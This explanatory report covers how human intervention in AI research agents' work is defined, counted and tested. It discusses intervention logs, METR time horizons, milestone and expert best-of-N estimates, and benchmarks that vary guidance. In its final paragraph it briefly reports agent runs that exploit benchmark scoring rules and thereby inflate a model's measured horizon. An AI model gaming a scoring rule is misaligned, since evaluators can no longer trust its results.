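# How much human intervention AI research agents need to complete hard subtasks

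## What counts as human intervention, and how it is counted

An AI research agent is an AI model, usually a language model, that works towards a goal in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a terminal or the web. Given a question or a specification, the agent reads papers, writes and runs programs, and uses the results to decide what to try next. Agents now carry out parts of research and engineering that would take a skilled person hours or days, mostly in AI research and software, with some work in mathematics, cryptography and the natural sciences. People often still step in to correct a mistake, suggest another method, restart a run that has stopped, or abandon an unproductive line of work. It is difficult to measure how much of this help hard tasks need, partly because "help" covers anything from typing a password to supplying the idea that makes the project work.

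### How an agent gets through a project

A model on its own produces only text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions, returns the results to the model, stores notes and keeps the process running. *MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for computational materials science in which the agent repeats a cycle. The harness first selects the project records that the current task requires, because the full history is too long for the model to take in at once. The agent proposes an action, a check compares the proposal with the current goal and plan, and the agent carries it out. Outputs and errors go into the records. The agent then revises its hypotheses and either continues, changes the plan, asks a person or stops. The trial project took 13,679 tool calls, each a single use of a program or command. In a chain that long, an early mistake,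 such as a wrong setting in the first simulation, spoils every later calculation that relies on it.

The steps group into subtasks, which are bounded pieces of work with an outcome that someone can judge, and which vary widely. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists over sixty tasks in six categories. It is modelled on O\*NET, a database of what people do in about 1,000 American jobs. Epoch AI split a task wherever it thought AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times, so the length of the list suggests that subtasks differ greatly in how soon AI could do them.

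Part of the unevenness comes from how much the person assigning the task leaves open. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, compares employees with different levels of experience. A new employee gets a defined repair (the export button is broken), a more experienced one gets a goal (find out why the network slows down under heavy load), and a senior one has to choose what the team should build next quarter. The repair is a verifiable task, since a program can test whether the button works. Choosing next quarter's work is an open-ended task, because judging the result or deciding when it is finished is part of the work. Agents are weaker at open-ended tasks. When METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot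 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Difficulty in human time

Researchers usually measure a subtask's difficulty by its human-time estimate, which is how long a skilled person would need to complete it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR gets these figures for its 228 software tasks. Engineers make timed attempts at each task, typically about four in total. An automatic scorer decides which attempts succeeded, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. In one task, highlighted by the newsletter Understanding AI, programmers took about eight hours to speed up a tool for testing trades on past data by writing custom code for graphics processors.

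From these times METR derives the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Write p(t) for the probability that a given model succeeds on tasks that take people time t. This probability falls as t grows, and the horizon is the t at which p(t) = 0.5. METR's original method fits the curve

log( p(t) / (1 − p(t)) ) = α − β log₂ t

where α reflects the model's ability and β is the amount by which the log-odds of success drop each time the task doubles in length. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β and the horizon is 2^(α/β). Anyone who wants four successes in five must set the left side to log 4, about 1.39, and the horizon shrinks by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). With β = 0.6, an invented value, that factor is about five: a model with a 50% horizon of five hours would have an 80% horizon of one hour.

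The horizon is the amount of human labour that a model can replace at a 50% success rate. It is not the length of time that the model can work independently, as METR (2026) points out, and models are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve. The horizon also doesn't measure how much help a model needs. METR runs the models without human intervention, so a ten-hour horizon means that the model fails on about half of the tasks that take people ten hours. It doesn't show whether a failed run needed one hint or a complete rewrite.

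The human times are also uncertain. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with such uncertainties included. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

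Human work is seldom timed outside such tests. A company whose staff give agents thousands of jobs cannot have an engineer repeat and time each one, so a model often estimates how long a person would take, using text about the task. These estimates deserve less trust than METR's figures because they aren't based on measured attempts.

Even if human time were measured perfectly, it would be an imperfect guide to difficulty for agents, because tasks that take people a long time are not always hard for agents. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI models and compared this with human time. Difficulty rose with human time overall, but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. It therefore increased much less from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in time. Tasks of the same length also vary in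 difficulty. According to a reanalysis of the same data, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, METR's method leaves out this variation and so overstates the 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten.

### Kinds of intervention

An intervention is anything a person does after the agent starts work that changes what it does next. Logistical interventions, such as supplying a password or restarting a stopped session, keep the agent running without giving it advice on the research. Research steering affects the goal, the method or the interpretation of results. An intervention log records every human input during a project, with its time and purpose. Fei and colleagues kept such a log and sorted the entries into seven categories. The examples in the right-hand column come from an imaginary project on training a small language model.

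| Category | What the person does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial specification | Sets the question, scope, constraints or computing resources | Find out whether smaller batches of data help; you have eight processors for a week |
| Domain clarification | Supplies missing scientific information or an interpretation | The error jumps on Tuesday because we changed the data that day |
| Local correction | Corrects a simulation setup, a software configuration or an analysis | You are averaging the wrong column |
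| Goal steering | Reprioritises, refines or redefines the goal | Batch size is a side issue; study the learning rate |
| Method constraint | Says that a method, model or route should or should not be used | Do not use the tiny model as a stand-in |
| Auditor escalation | Resolves an uncertainty or conflict that the system cannot settle with good reason | Two runs disagree; trust the second |
| Termination decision | Stops or redirects the research | Stop here and write it up |

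The Auditor in the sixth row is a second agent that checks the first agent's work and can call for a person. The scheme is better than a single total because it separates fixing a script from changing a goal. However, it has no row for purely logistical help, so anyone who restarts a stopped session must either record this as a local correction or leave it out. The rows also overlap, since a decision to redirect the project fits two of them equally well.

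Fei and colleagues also split the total number of interventions, H, into two parts, H = H_cap + H_run. H_cap covers technical corrections that are stored as instructions in the harness, so that a person should not have to correct the same fault twice. H_run covers what each new project will need again, chiefly the opening specification and the decisions at major forks. They argue that H_run is the proper measure of autonomy, because H_cap shrinks towards zero over further projects. It may, but their evidence comes from only one project, in which four of the sixteen inputs counted towards H_cap, and a new project may well bring new faults. A measure of how much help that one project needed should include all sixteen.

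### Where the definition gets difficult

The MatHarness count includes the first prompt as one of its sixteen inputs. Under the definition above, that prompt is not an intervention, because it comes before the run starts. But a prompt can contain a lot of help. Fei and colleagues gave their system an objective and deliberately left out a step-by-step protocol. If someone instead wrote a three-page prompt naming the method, the settings and the pitfalls to avoid, they would be steering the system in advance, and the count would still be zero. No definition fully solves this problem, so the sensible practice is to leave the prompt out of the count and publish it alongside.

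A click on "allow" is hard to classify because it can be either logistical or research steering. It is logistical if the agent asks whether it may run a command and the person approves by reflex, since the click only keeps the agent running. It is research steering if the person chooses between two routes, or reads a plan closely enough that they might really have refused it. The classification can change the count substantially. Nine of the sixteen MatHarness entries are approvals or escalations, so excluding them would more than halve the total.

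Restarting an agent after it reaches a usage limit is logistical if the agent resumes where it stopped. If the person restarting it also goes back to an earlier version or tells it what to try next, they have steered the research, and the log should record that separately.

A reviewer's comments on a draft count as interventions if the agent receives them and revises the paper. They can be heavy interventions, since a reviewer who notices that a conclusion does not follow has contributed to the science. If the agent's task ended with the draft, the comments belong to a later stage. Whoever keeps the log therefore has to set the task's end point before the work begins, or the count will depend on when they chose to stop logging.

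The figures are most likely to be distorted when someone fixes a bug in the agent's finished output without telling anyone. The fix doesn't change what the agent does next, so it doesn't meet the definition of an intervention. But it would be wrong to record an unassisted success, meaning a task completed correctly with no intervention after the initial instructions, because the agent's output was incorrect. Judging the output as the agent left it avoids this error. To address silent repairs, MatHarness forbids people to edit files directly or steer the agent off the record, and requires everything they do to be logged.

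### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Even a complete log yields several figures that sound alike:

- The overall success rate is the number of successful tasks, helped or not, divided by all tasks.
- The unassisted success rate is the number of tasks that succeeded with no intervention, divided by all tasks.
- The share of successes that had help is the number of helped successes divided by all successes.
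- Interventions per task is the total number of interventions, or their total weight, divided by all tasks.

Suppose a team gives an agent 100 tasks and it completes 60, 33 of them with human help. The overall success rate is 60%. The agent completed the other 27 tasks alone, so its unassisted success rate is 27%. The share of successes that had help is 33/60, or 55%. The unassisted rate can be calculated from the other two figures, since 60% × (1 − 55%) = 27%. But a reader who sees only the overall rate will get a very different impression of the agent from one who sees only the unassisted rate.

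The fourth figure requires more information. Suppose that people also stepped in on 20 of the 40 failed tasks, and made 159 interventions in total on the 53 tasks where they stepped in. That is an average of 1.59 interventions per task overall, or three per task that had any. If 150 of them were permission clicks and nine were changes of method, the plain count is a poor measure of how much help the agents needed. Weighting interventions by kind or by the minutes people spent is better, although weighting by time can undervalue a ten-second remark from an expert that saves the project.

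The 27% figure is closer to a lower bound than an estimate of how often the agent would have succeeded without help, because some of the 33 tasks that succeeded with help might have succeeded anyway, if people stepped in early or out of impatience. Comparing helped tasks with unhelped ones does not measure the effect of help. In the example, 33 of 53 helped tasks succeeded (62%), against 27 of 47 unhelped ones (57%). If people mostly stepped in where the agent was struggling, help may have raised the success rate by far more than five points. Measuring the effect requires running the same tasks both with and without help.

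### Automation levels

Success rates add up single tasks. For a whole kind of work, such as monitoring training runs, Epoch AI proposed a scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic has since adopted it for an index of Claude's part in its own research, with the levels written AL0 to AL5, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). In Epoch AI's rubric the levels run as follows:

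- AL0: people do not use AI, or it adds nothing.
- AL1, marginal: AI is occasionally convenient for look-ups, brainstorming or polishing text, but does not change how the work goes or who does it.
- AL2, assists: AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything.
- AL3, collaborates: AI does large chunks under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and stitches the pieces together.
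- AL4, leads: AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.
- AL5, autonomous: AI does the work end to end with little or no human involvement.

The definition of AL4, the level at which AI "leads" the work, includes course correction by people. An AL4 rating therefore doesn't show how often people had to correct the AI, which could be once a month or thirty times a day. The top of the scale is also defined a little loosely. Epoch AI's wording allows slight human involvement, whereas AL5 as IT之家 describes it requires no person at all. Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective, and a Claude model assigns the levels in Anthropic's index.

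### What a low count can mean

If a log of a week's work contains no interventions, the agent may have been good enough to need none. The task may also have been easy for it, perhaps a series of routine steps that a person would find tedious, or the person supervising it may not have been watching.

Chan and colleagues' term "oversight gap" is useful for describing this last possibility. It means the difference between the oversight that the work needs and the oversight that people achieve, where oversight is understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Someone who gives instructions to a coding agent and then does not supervise it widens the gap while recording very few interventions. The need for oversight may also be growing, because agents work faster than people and produce more experiments, code and decisions per hour to review. Chan and colleagues add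 that researchers who stop doing hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge of a codebase that they need to identify errors. An intervention count that falls over the years could therefore reflect better agents or worse supervisors, and an outsider cannot tell which from the count alone.

Software can also take over corrections from people. The Auditor in MatHarness can request a missing control, have the plan revised, remove an unsupported claim or return the work to an earlier stable state, all without a person, and none of this is counted as human intervention. The count is therefore a reasonable measure of how much labour a laboratory must supply, but a misleading measure of whether the first agent could have done the job alone.

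A log can help separate these explanations if it also records when the person looked and chose to do nothing. Somebody who reads the results every evening for a week and lets the agent carry on makes a judgement each time, but most counts would be the same if nobody had opened the file.

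## Tests that give the agent help in measured amounts

Unlike an intervention log alone, a controlled test can measure the effect of help. The experimenter decides beforehand how much help the agent will get, runs the same task with more and less help, and compares the scores. Researchers have varied the help by completing early stages for the agent, choosing among its proposed next steps, leaving parts of a program in place, and writing hints in more or less detail.

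### Measuring help in order to subtract it

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a model help to estimate how often it would succeed without any. They were interested in very hard tasks, where even a small chance of success might matter for safety. Measuring that chance by running the whole task is slow, because if the true success rate is one in a thousand, a tester needs about a thousand runs, on average, to see one success.

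In their milestone method, the tester divides the task into milestones, intermediate results that the agent must reach in a fixed order. The agent starts each stage as if it had completed the earlier ones, with a solution written by a person standing in for its own work. The tester then multiplies the success rates of the stages. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, give the estimate in a slightly simplified form:

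P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Here P(M₂ | M₁) is the probability that the agent reaches the second milestone once the first is complete.

Suppose an agent has to train an image classifier to a set accuracy. It prepares the data correctly in 40 of 50 runs. Starting from correct data, it gets the training program to work in 25 of 50 runs, and starting from a working program, it reaches the accuracy in 5 of 50. Multiplying these rates gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04, so the agent would complete the whole task alone in an estimated 4% of attempts. The stage rates also show where help would matter most, because a stage's rate becomes 1 when a person does it. Although each counts as one intervention, preparing the data for the agent would raise its success rate from 4% to 5%, whereas doing the final tuning would raise it to 40%.

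If the agent never gets through some stage, the product is zero. For such cases Phuong and colleagues proposed a method called expert best-of-N. At every step the model writes N possible continuations, and the tester sorts them from most to least probable, using the model's own probabilities. An expert reads down the list and takes the first continuation that looks like progress. If that is number i on the list, the help costs

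log₂( i(i + 1) ) bits

where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The cost depends on how far down the expert had to read, and the length of the list doesn't enter into it. Behind the formula lies an assumption that the right continuation is number i with probability 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first, 1/6 for the second, 1/12 for the third and so on. These fractions add up to 1 over an endless list. The estimated chance of unassisted success is their product over all the expert's choices:

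P(task) = 1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) × … × 1/(iₖ(iₖ + 1))

If a task takes three steps and the expert picks the first continuation, then the third, then the second, the expert has given 1 + 3.58 + 2.58 bits of help, or about 7.2 bits. The estimated chance that the agent would have completed the task alone is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6 = 1/144, or 0.7%.

### Why both estimates came out too low

Højmark and colleagues tried both methods on ten tasks that were easy enough to measure the true success rate directly, with 100 complete runs each. The tasks were small, such as debugging a script or following a trail of puzzles through a set of folders, and the models were GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5. Both methods underestimated what the agents could do. The table gives five of the tasks and the average over all ten.

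| Task | Measured success rate | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Calculating quantities of freon | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Puzzle trail through folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Debugging a program | 40% | 36% | 5% |
| Changing a script twice | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 58% | 44% | 3% |

Højmark and colleagues prove that, for a given number of runs per stage, the milestone method's estimates vary less from one experiment to the next than a plain success rate does. But the method counts only successes that pass through every milestone in the set order, so an agent that reaches the right answer by another route gets no credit. When the researchers graded complete runs by the same rule, the estimates fitted well, and only one task's true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence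 interval. When they graded only the final answer, seven of ten fell outside. They had also chosen tasks with a natural order. The underestimate would probably be worse for a large program with several bugs that an agent could fix in any order.

A more basic fault of expert best-of-N is how it corrects for the expert's influence. In importance sampling, statisticians study a rare event by sampling from a situation where it is common and multiplying each result by a weight. The correct weight here is p/q, where p is the probability of the step when the agent acts alone and q is its probability when the expert chooses. If nearly every continuation on the list would have worked, the expert changed almost nothing and the weight should be close to 1. But the formula 1/(i(i + 1)) never gives more than 1/2. Eight steps in which the expert accepts the top suggestion give (1/2)⁸, or 0.4%, which matches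 the estimate for the doubling task that the agent completes 96% of the time. Højmark and colleagues also had to leave failed expert runs out of the average, since a failure would correspond to infinitely many bits. Leaving them out raises the estimates, which were still far too low.

A better conversion from bits to probability can't fully fix this. Højmark and colleagues imagine adding trivial steps to the end of an easy task, such as printing a greeting after fixing a bug. Each step adds at least one bit but hardly changes the chance of success, so enough of them would give an easy task as many bits as a very hard one. Permission clicks inflate a simple count of interventions in the same way.

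Neither figure is a safe estimate of unassisted success on a realistic task. The milestone rates are still useful for finding the stage where a person's time would help most, provided there is more or less one way to complete the task.

### Leaving part of the code in place

In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) helped an agent by giving it varying amounts of working code. They took the published code of four machine-learning papers that other researchers had already replicated, and deleted between one and five functions (named blocks of code, 26 lines long on average) at a time from a pool of 85. The agent had the rest of the code, the text of the paper with its numerical results removed, and the command that runs the experiments. It passed if every result came within 5% of what the original code produced.

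With one function missing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 36.5% of the time and GPT-4o 35.3%. With two missing, their pass rates fell to 9.6% and 8.5%. With five missing, most models almost never passed. A person who wrote one of two missing functions would therefore have nearly quadrupled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pass rate.

Most of the fall from 36.5% to 9.6% is what we would expect when an agent has to get two functions right instead of one, though Kim and colleagues treat it as a sign of how hard it is to approach full replication. If its errors were independent, an agent that gets one function right 36.5% of the time would get two right 13% of the time. The observed 9.6% is lower, so the second gap does seem to make the first somewhat harder to fill. In longer projects, if each piece of work succeeds about a third of the time, help with any single piece leaves the project likely to fail elsewhere.

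The paper's text helped the agent much less than code did, at least while most of the code was still there. With one function missing, GPT-4o's pass rate was 35.3% with the paper and 34.1% without it, because it could often infer what the missing function did from the surrounding functions. The paper helped more as more code was removed, and with four functions missing and no paper, the agent failed completely. An explanation evidently helps less when the agent has other information that can substitute for it.

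Kim and colleagues also measured a lighter form of help: choosing among the agent's attempts. GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 35.3% to 48.2% when it made five attempts and a perfect judge picked the best. When the model judged its own attempts, it achieved only part of that gain. A person who can recognise a correct result, even if they can't produce one, could therefore raise the pass rate by up to about 13 percentage points in this test.

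Agents can correct some mistakes without a person's help. When the computer reports the mistake, an agent already has much of the help it needs. The GPT-4o agent passed 35.3% of the tasks when it could decide what to do next, but 8.3% when it followed a fixed sequence of steps. The agents' first attempt crashed in 69% of runs, and in 29% of runs they recovered to a working program.

### Pseudocode, prose and papers

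Hints can describe the same program change in different forms, and the form can matter a great deal. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) drew its tasks from a public competition to train GPT-2, an early language model, as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Entrants cut the training time from 45 minutes to under three in about a year. For each of 19 records, an agent received the previous record-holder's program and had to match the next improvement. It could also receive hints as pseudocode (an outline of the program in half-formal language), a prose description, a short mock research paper, or a combination.

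The score is the fraction of the human speedup that the agent recovers:

(old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If the old record is ten minutes and the new one is eight, an agent that reaches nine has recovered half the improvement. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. Zhao and colleagues ran every model with five search procedures, and the figures below are averages over the five.

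| Model | Pseudocode | Prose | Mock paper | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 41% | 20% | 16% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13% | 7% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 16% | 18% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 9% | 18% | 23% |

All four models did better with pseudocode than with prose. Zhao and colleagues call pseudocode the most useful single hint, and it was for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, which recovered twice as much with pseudocode as with prose. But Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 did about equally well with pseudocode and the mock paper, and Claude did better with the mock paper.

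More help sometimes lowered the agents' scores. Adding the prose description to the pseudocode lowered o3-mini's score with all five search procedures. One record depended on a software module so recent that it may not have been in the models' training data. When Zhao and colleagues gave the agents the module's documentation, scores fell slightly, from 10% to 6% for o3-mini.

In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave o3-mini all three hints but had it build each improvement on its own earlier program instead of the human record-holder's. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, about 20% of the second and none of the third. Starting from the human program, it had recovered about 60% of the second. The hints were as detailed as before, so the agent did worse because it no longer had a sound program to build on. Tests that restart the agent from a correct state at every stage, as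 the milestone method does, don't measure this loss.

Both of these 2025 benchmarks tested models that are now well out of date, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to how current agents perform. The comparisons between kinds of help are more likely to hold for newer models, but the differences between models in the table make even that uncertain.

### Naming the method or spelling out the steps

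The largest of the graded tests, *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), covers whole research projects. It has 60 tasks in 11 fields, from mathematics to medicine, and each task has four prompts that give progressively less guidance. The data, required outputs and scoring are the same for all four prompts.

In one task, the agent receives measurements of a pattern that changes over time on a flat surface and has to predict what the pattern will look like later. The full-guidance prompt, B1, gives the equation that governs the pattern, how to represent it numerically, and the formulas for stepping it forward in time. B2 names the family of equation and the kinds of numerical method that suit it. B3 gives only the data, the goal and the list of outputs. B4 adds distractions to B3, including wrong guesses about the physics and chatter about sport and semiconductor markets.

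Zhou and colleagues tested 18 configurations, each combining a model at a particular setting with a harness. The mean score, out of 100, was 50.91 with full guidance, 29.10 with only the method, and 26.62 with neither. The distractions made no real difference, with a mean of 26.99. These are averages of graded scores, so 50.91 does not mean the agents completed half of the projects.

| Configuration | Full guidance (B1) | Method only (B2) | Goal and data only (B3) |
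|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, "ultra" reasoning | 71.8 | 49.6 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 (single run) | 72.3 | 45.8 | 40.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, "xhigh" reasoning | 62.8 | 43.0 | 40.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.6 | 35.3 | 29.3 |
| Mean of all 18 | 50.9 | 29.1 | 26.6 |

Removing the detailed steps lowered the agents' scores by 21.82 points on average, and removing the method as well lowered them by only another 2.48. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the agents struggle mainly to turn a method into a working procedure, and much less to choose the method.

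The evidence for that is good, but it separates the two less cleanly than it first appears. In the example, B1 supplies the governing equation as well as the steps, and working out that equation from the data is arguably the most scientific part of the project. The 21.82 points therefore partly reflect missing knowledge about the problem, not just missing instructions. The test also measures the value of a method's name only for agents that have no detailed steps. An agent that cannot carry out a spectral simulation gains little from being told to use one. If agents get better at carrying out methods, advice on which one to choose might become more valuable, or the agents might by then choose well enough themselves. The table gives some support to the second possibility, since its strongest configuration, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, scored about the same with the method as without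 it.

Partial guidance also increased the number of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Agents given only the method used 6.91 million tokens per task, more than they used with no guidance, while agents given full guidance used 4.35 million. Zhou and colleagues suggest that naming a method commits the agent to a direction but leaves it to reconstruct the details. A supervisor who says only "use a spectral solver" may therefore make the run longer without making the result much better.

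A better model can make up for a lot of missing guidance. With no advice on method, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting scored 51.6, slightly more than the average configuration scored with a complete recipe. That was 72% of Sol's own score with the recipe, while the average configuration kept 52% of its score. Sol still scored 20 points lower without the recipe, so in August 2026 the best system in the test could still gain a lot from a person who knew how to do the work.

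High-level advice sometimes helps more. In *The Agent's First Day* (2026), a test of workplace tasks, hand-written hints about strategy raised GPT-4o's average score on a set of hard tasks from 0.24 to 0.83. The agent in that test has to explore to find out what the job requires, and a hint can save it that exploration. *ASI-Bench* provides the goal and the data from the start, so the remaining work is mostly laborious execution. GPT-4o is also a much older model and more likely to go off track.

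Across these tests, agents improved most when the help was close to the finished work. Code and detailed steps produced the big gains, pseudocode helped one model a lot, and a method's name or prose description usually added little. No one has compared all of these on the same tasks with the same model, so this ranking is only a reasonable inference.

### What stronger agents still gain

Results from two late-2026 benchmarks that used newer models suggest that guidance now matters mainly in particular circumstances. *CompMat-Bench* (Zhang, Felix and colleagues, 2026) used steps from 15 published studies in computational materials science and varied both the guidance and the length of the work. The full prompt contains advice on method, which the reduced prompt leaves out. In a single task, the agent does one step, starting from correct results for the earlier ones. In a workflow, it has to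 do three or four linked steps itself. The figures are pass rates.

| Model | Single task, full guidance | Single task, reduced | Workflow, full guidance | Workflow, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63% | 54% | 42% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90% | 83% | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88% | 88% | 92% | 75% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well on single tasks with and without the advice, and it also coped with the long workflows when it had the advice. Its pass rate fell only when it had neither a correct starting point nor guidance on method. Gemini 4 Argon, a more recent model, followed the same pattern, passing all 24 workflow runs with full guidance and 21 without it. Either kind of help seems to be enough for a strong agent. However, the numbers are small, since each agent ran only eight workflows three times under each condition, and the drop for GPT-5.6 Sol amounts to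 four runs out of 24.

The same model scored more than 20 points lower in *ASI-Bench* without the guidance. The two results are compatible, because the reduced prompts in *CompMat-Bench* remove much less. In 18 of the 52 tasks that have a reduced version, the prompt omits only explanations or hints. Each task is also a single step of a project, whereas *ASI-Bench* sets whole projects.

In *SciResearch-Eval*, Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) tested more specific advice, aimed at a mistake they knew the models made. The agent has to measure how well a sample of material conducts and stores heat. It designs a few heating experiments, fits a simulator to the results, and reports each property with a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value. In the difficult tasks, the simulator lacks some real physics, such as a glued joint inside the sample, so the fit can look excellent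 even when the answer is wrong.

For a reported range from l to u, both on a logarithmic scale, the score is

(u − l) + 40 × (distance by which the range misses the true value)

and lower is better. If the true conductivity is 0.70, a report of 0.68 to 0.72 scores 0.025, while a confident and wrong 1.15 to 1.25 scores 8.66. At their default settings, the ranges reported by Claude Opus 5.5 contained the truth 62% of the time on these tasks. Sonnet 5.5 managed 56% and Haiku 5.5 managed 49%.

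Weston and colleagues then added one of three paragraphs to the prompt. General advice on good scientific practice helped Opus a little but didn't help Sonnet or Haiku. A warning that the simulator might be wrong, with an instruction to widen the ranges accordingly, had no effect. The third described a strategy that a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, had used without prompting: find conditions under which the simulator is accurate, check that it fits there, and use only the data from those conditions. This improved the scores by a factor of 2.5 for Opus, 1.6 for Sonnet and 1.8 for Haiku, and the gains persisted on a fresh set of tasks. The estimates moved closer to the truth, but the ranges also narrowed, so the share of ranges containing the truth hardly rose, by four points for Opus, zero for Sonnet and seven for Haiku.

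The successful hint worked best when the agent could turn it into a single action. When the material's conductivity changed with temperature, Opus and Sonnet learned to heat the sample gently, which solved the problem. When the flaw was a glued joint, the agent had to reason about where in the sample the temperature dropped, and the hint did not help. A supervisor's advice to "measure where your model is valid" may be correct but still leave the hard part to the agent.

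Extra reasoning did far more than the hint. When Opus was set to think longer before acting, its score improved by a factor of 28 and its ranges contained the true value 97% of the time. The cost rose from $0.14 to $1.54 per attempt. So Opus was already capable of avoiding the mistake, and more computing could replace a person's correction. The older and open-weight models gained nothing detectable from their highest settings. Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model, reached 99% at its default setting with no hint, so a newer model may not need help that its predecessor clearly needed.

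### A hint in advance and a person who reacts

All of these benchmarks fix their guidance before the agent starts. A supervisor usually waits until they notice that something has gone wrong, then responds to it, so live help could be more or less effective than the tests suggest.

*CompMat-Bench* describes a failure that a watching expert might have caught. Zhang and colleagues found 15 failed runs in a workflow on the magnetic behaviour of chromium nitride. In nine of them, the agent's own output showed that an intermediate calculation had gone wrong, for instance with values four to eight times as large as in the successful runs, but the agent carried on to the next stage. One remark at that moment might have prevented the failure. To prevent such failures with written hints, someone would have to foresee each likely one.

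The full-guidance prompts in *ASI-Bench* describe methods that are known to work, because every task comes with a program that generates the reference answer. In real research, a supervisor may be unsure of the method or wrong about it. The 24-point gap between full guidance and none therefore reflects the value of advice from someone who has already solved the problem. Live help could add more than that, because the agents still scored only about half marks with full guidance, and a person might have corrected some of the remaining errors.

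Such a gap also can't be converted into a number of interventions. Twenty-four points might correspond to one well-timed correction per project or to thirty, and the tests don't measure how much of a person's time either would take. The benchmarks also fix the goal in advance, while supervisors often influence a project by changing its goal. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) comes closer to testing this kind of influence. An agent has to create a new benchmark, and a person provides either one sentence about what it should measure or a detailed specification with a chosen list of reference material. But the person still gives this input at the proposal stage, before most of the work.

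*PersonaScienceBench* (2026) includes a version of *ASI-Bench* in which the agent can get help through conversation. The agent receives the B3 prompt, which has no advice on method, while a simulated researcher holds the advice from B2. The agent submits its plan for approval and later presents its results for review, and the simulated researcher can pass on the advice during this process. In the original benchmark, the same kind of advice raised scores by about 2.5 points when it was printed in the prompt. If it raised them much more in conversation, the difference would be a first measurement of what good timing adds.

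## What agents achieve when nobody helps them

In other tests, the agent receives a task, a budget and some computers, and nobody comments on its research until it has finished. These tests come closest to measuring unassisted success, although the runs still need some logistical help. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that METR often has to restart runs because the software that hosts them breaks.

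Results depend heavily on whether the task is verifiable or open-ended. On verifiable tasks, agents now often complete work that takes people a day or more. In the most detailed test of open-ended research so far, agents could do all the engineering but still produced papers that experts rejected.

### Tasks that take people a day or more

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models reached METR time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America, the previous version of METR's chart showed them doubling about every four months.

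METR needed longer tasks to measure the best models, and in May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing set. The tasks in that set are self-contained pieces of software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check whether the agent succeeded. A long task must also be hard to divide. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system can be a single task that takes many hours, because each repair reveals the next fault. The people who set the human times had about five years' experience on average and worked from the same instructions as the agents. They didn't know the code beforehand, so their times are closer to those of a new employee than of someone familiar with the project.

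Human completion times are least certain for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found the doubling time robust but could not rule out one bias that might change it. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, their recorded times are too short, and the horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. METR's reviewers also have to decide how to treat runs that exploit the scoring rule, and METR (2026) acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on those decisions.

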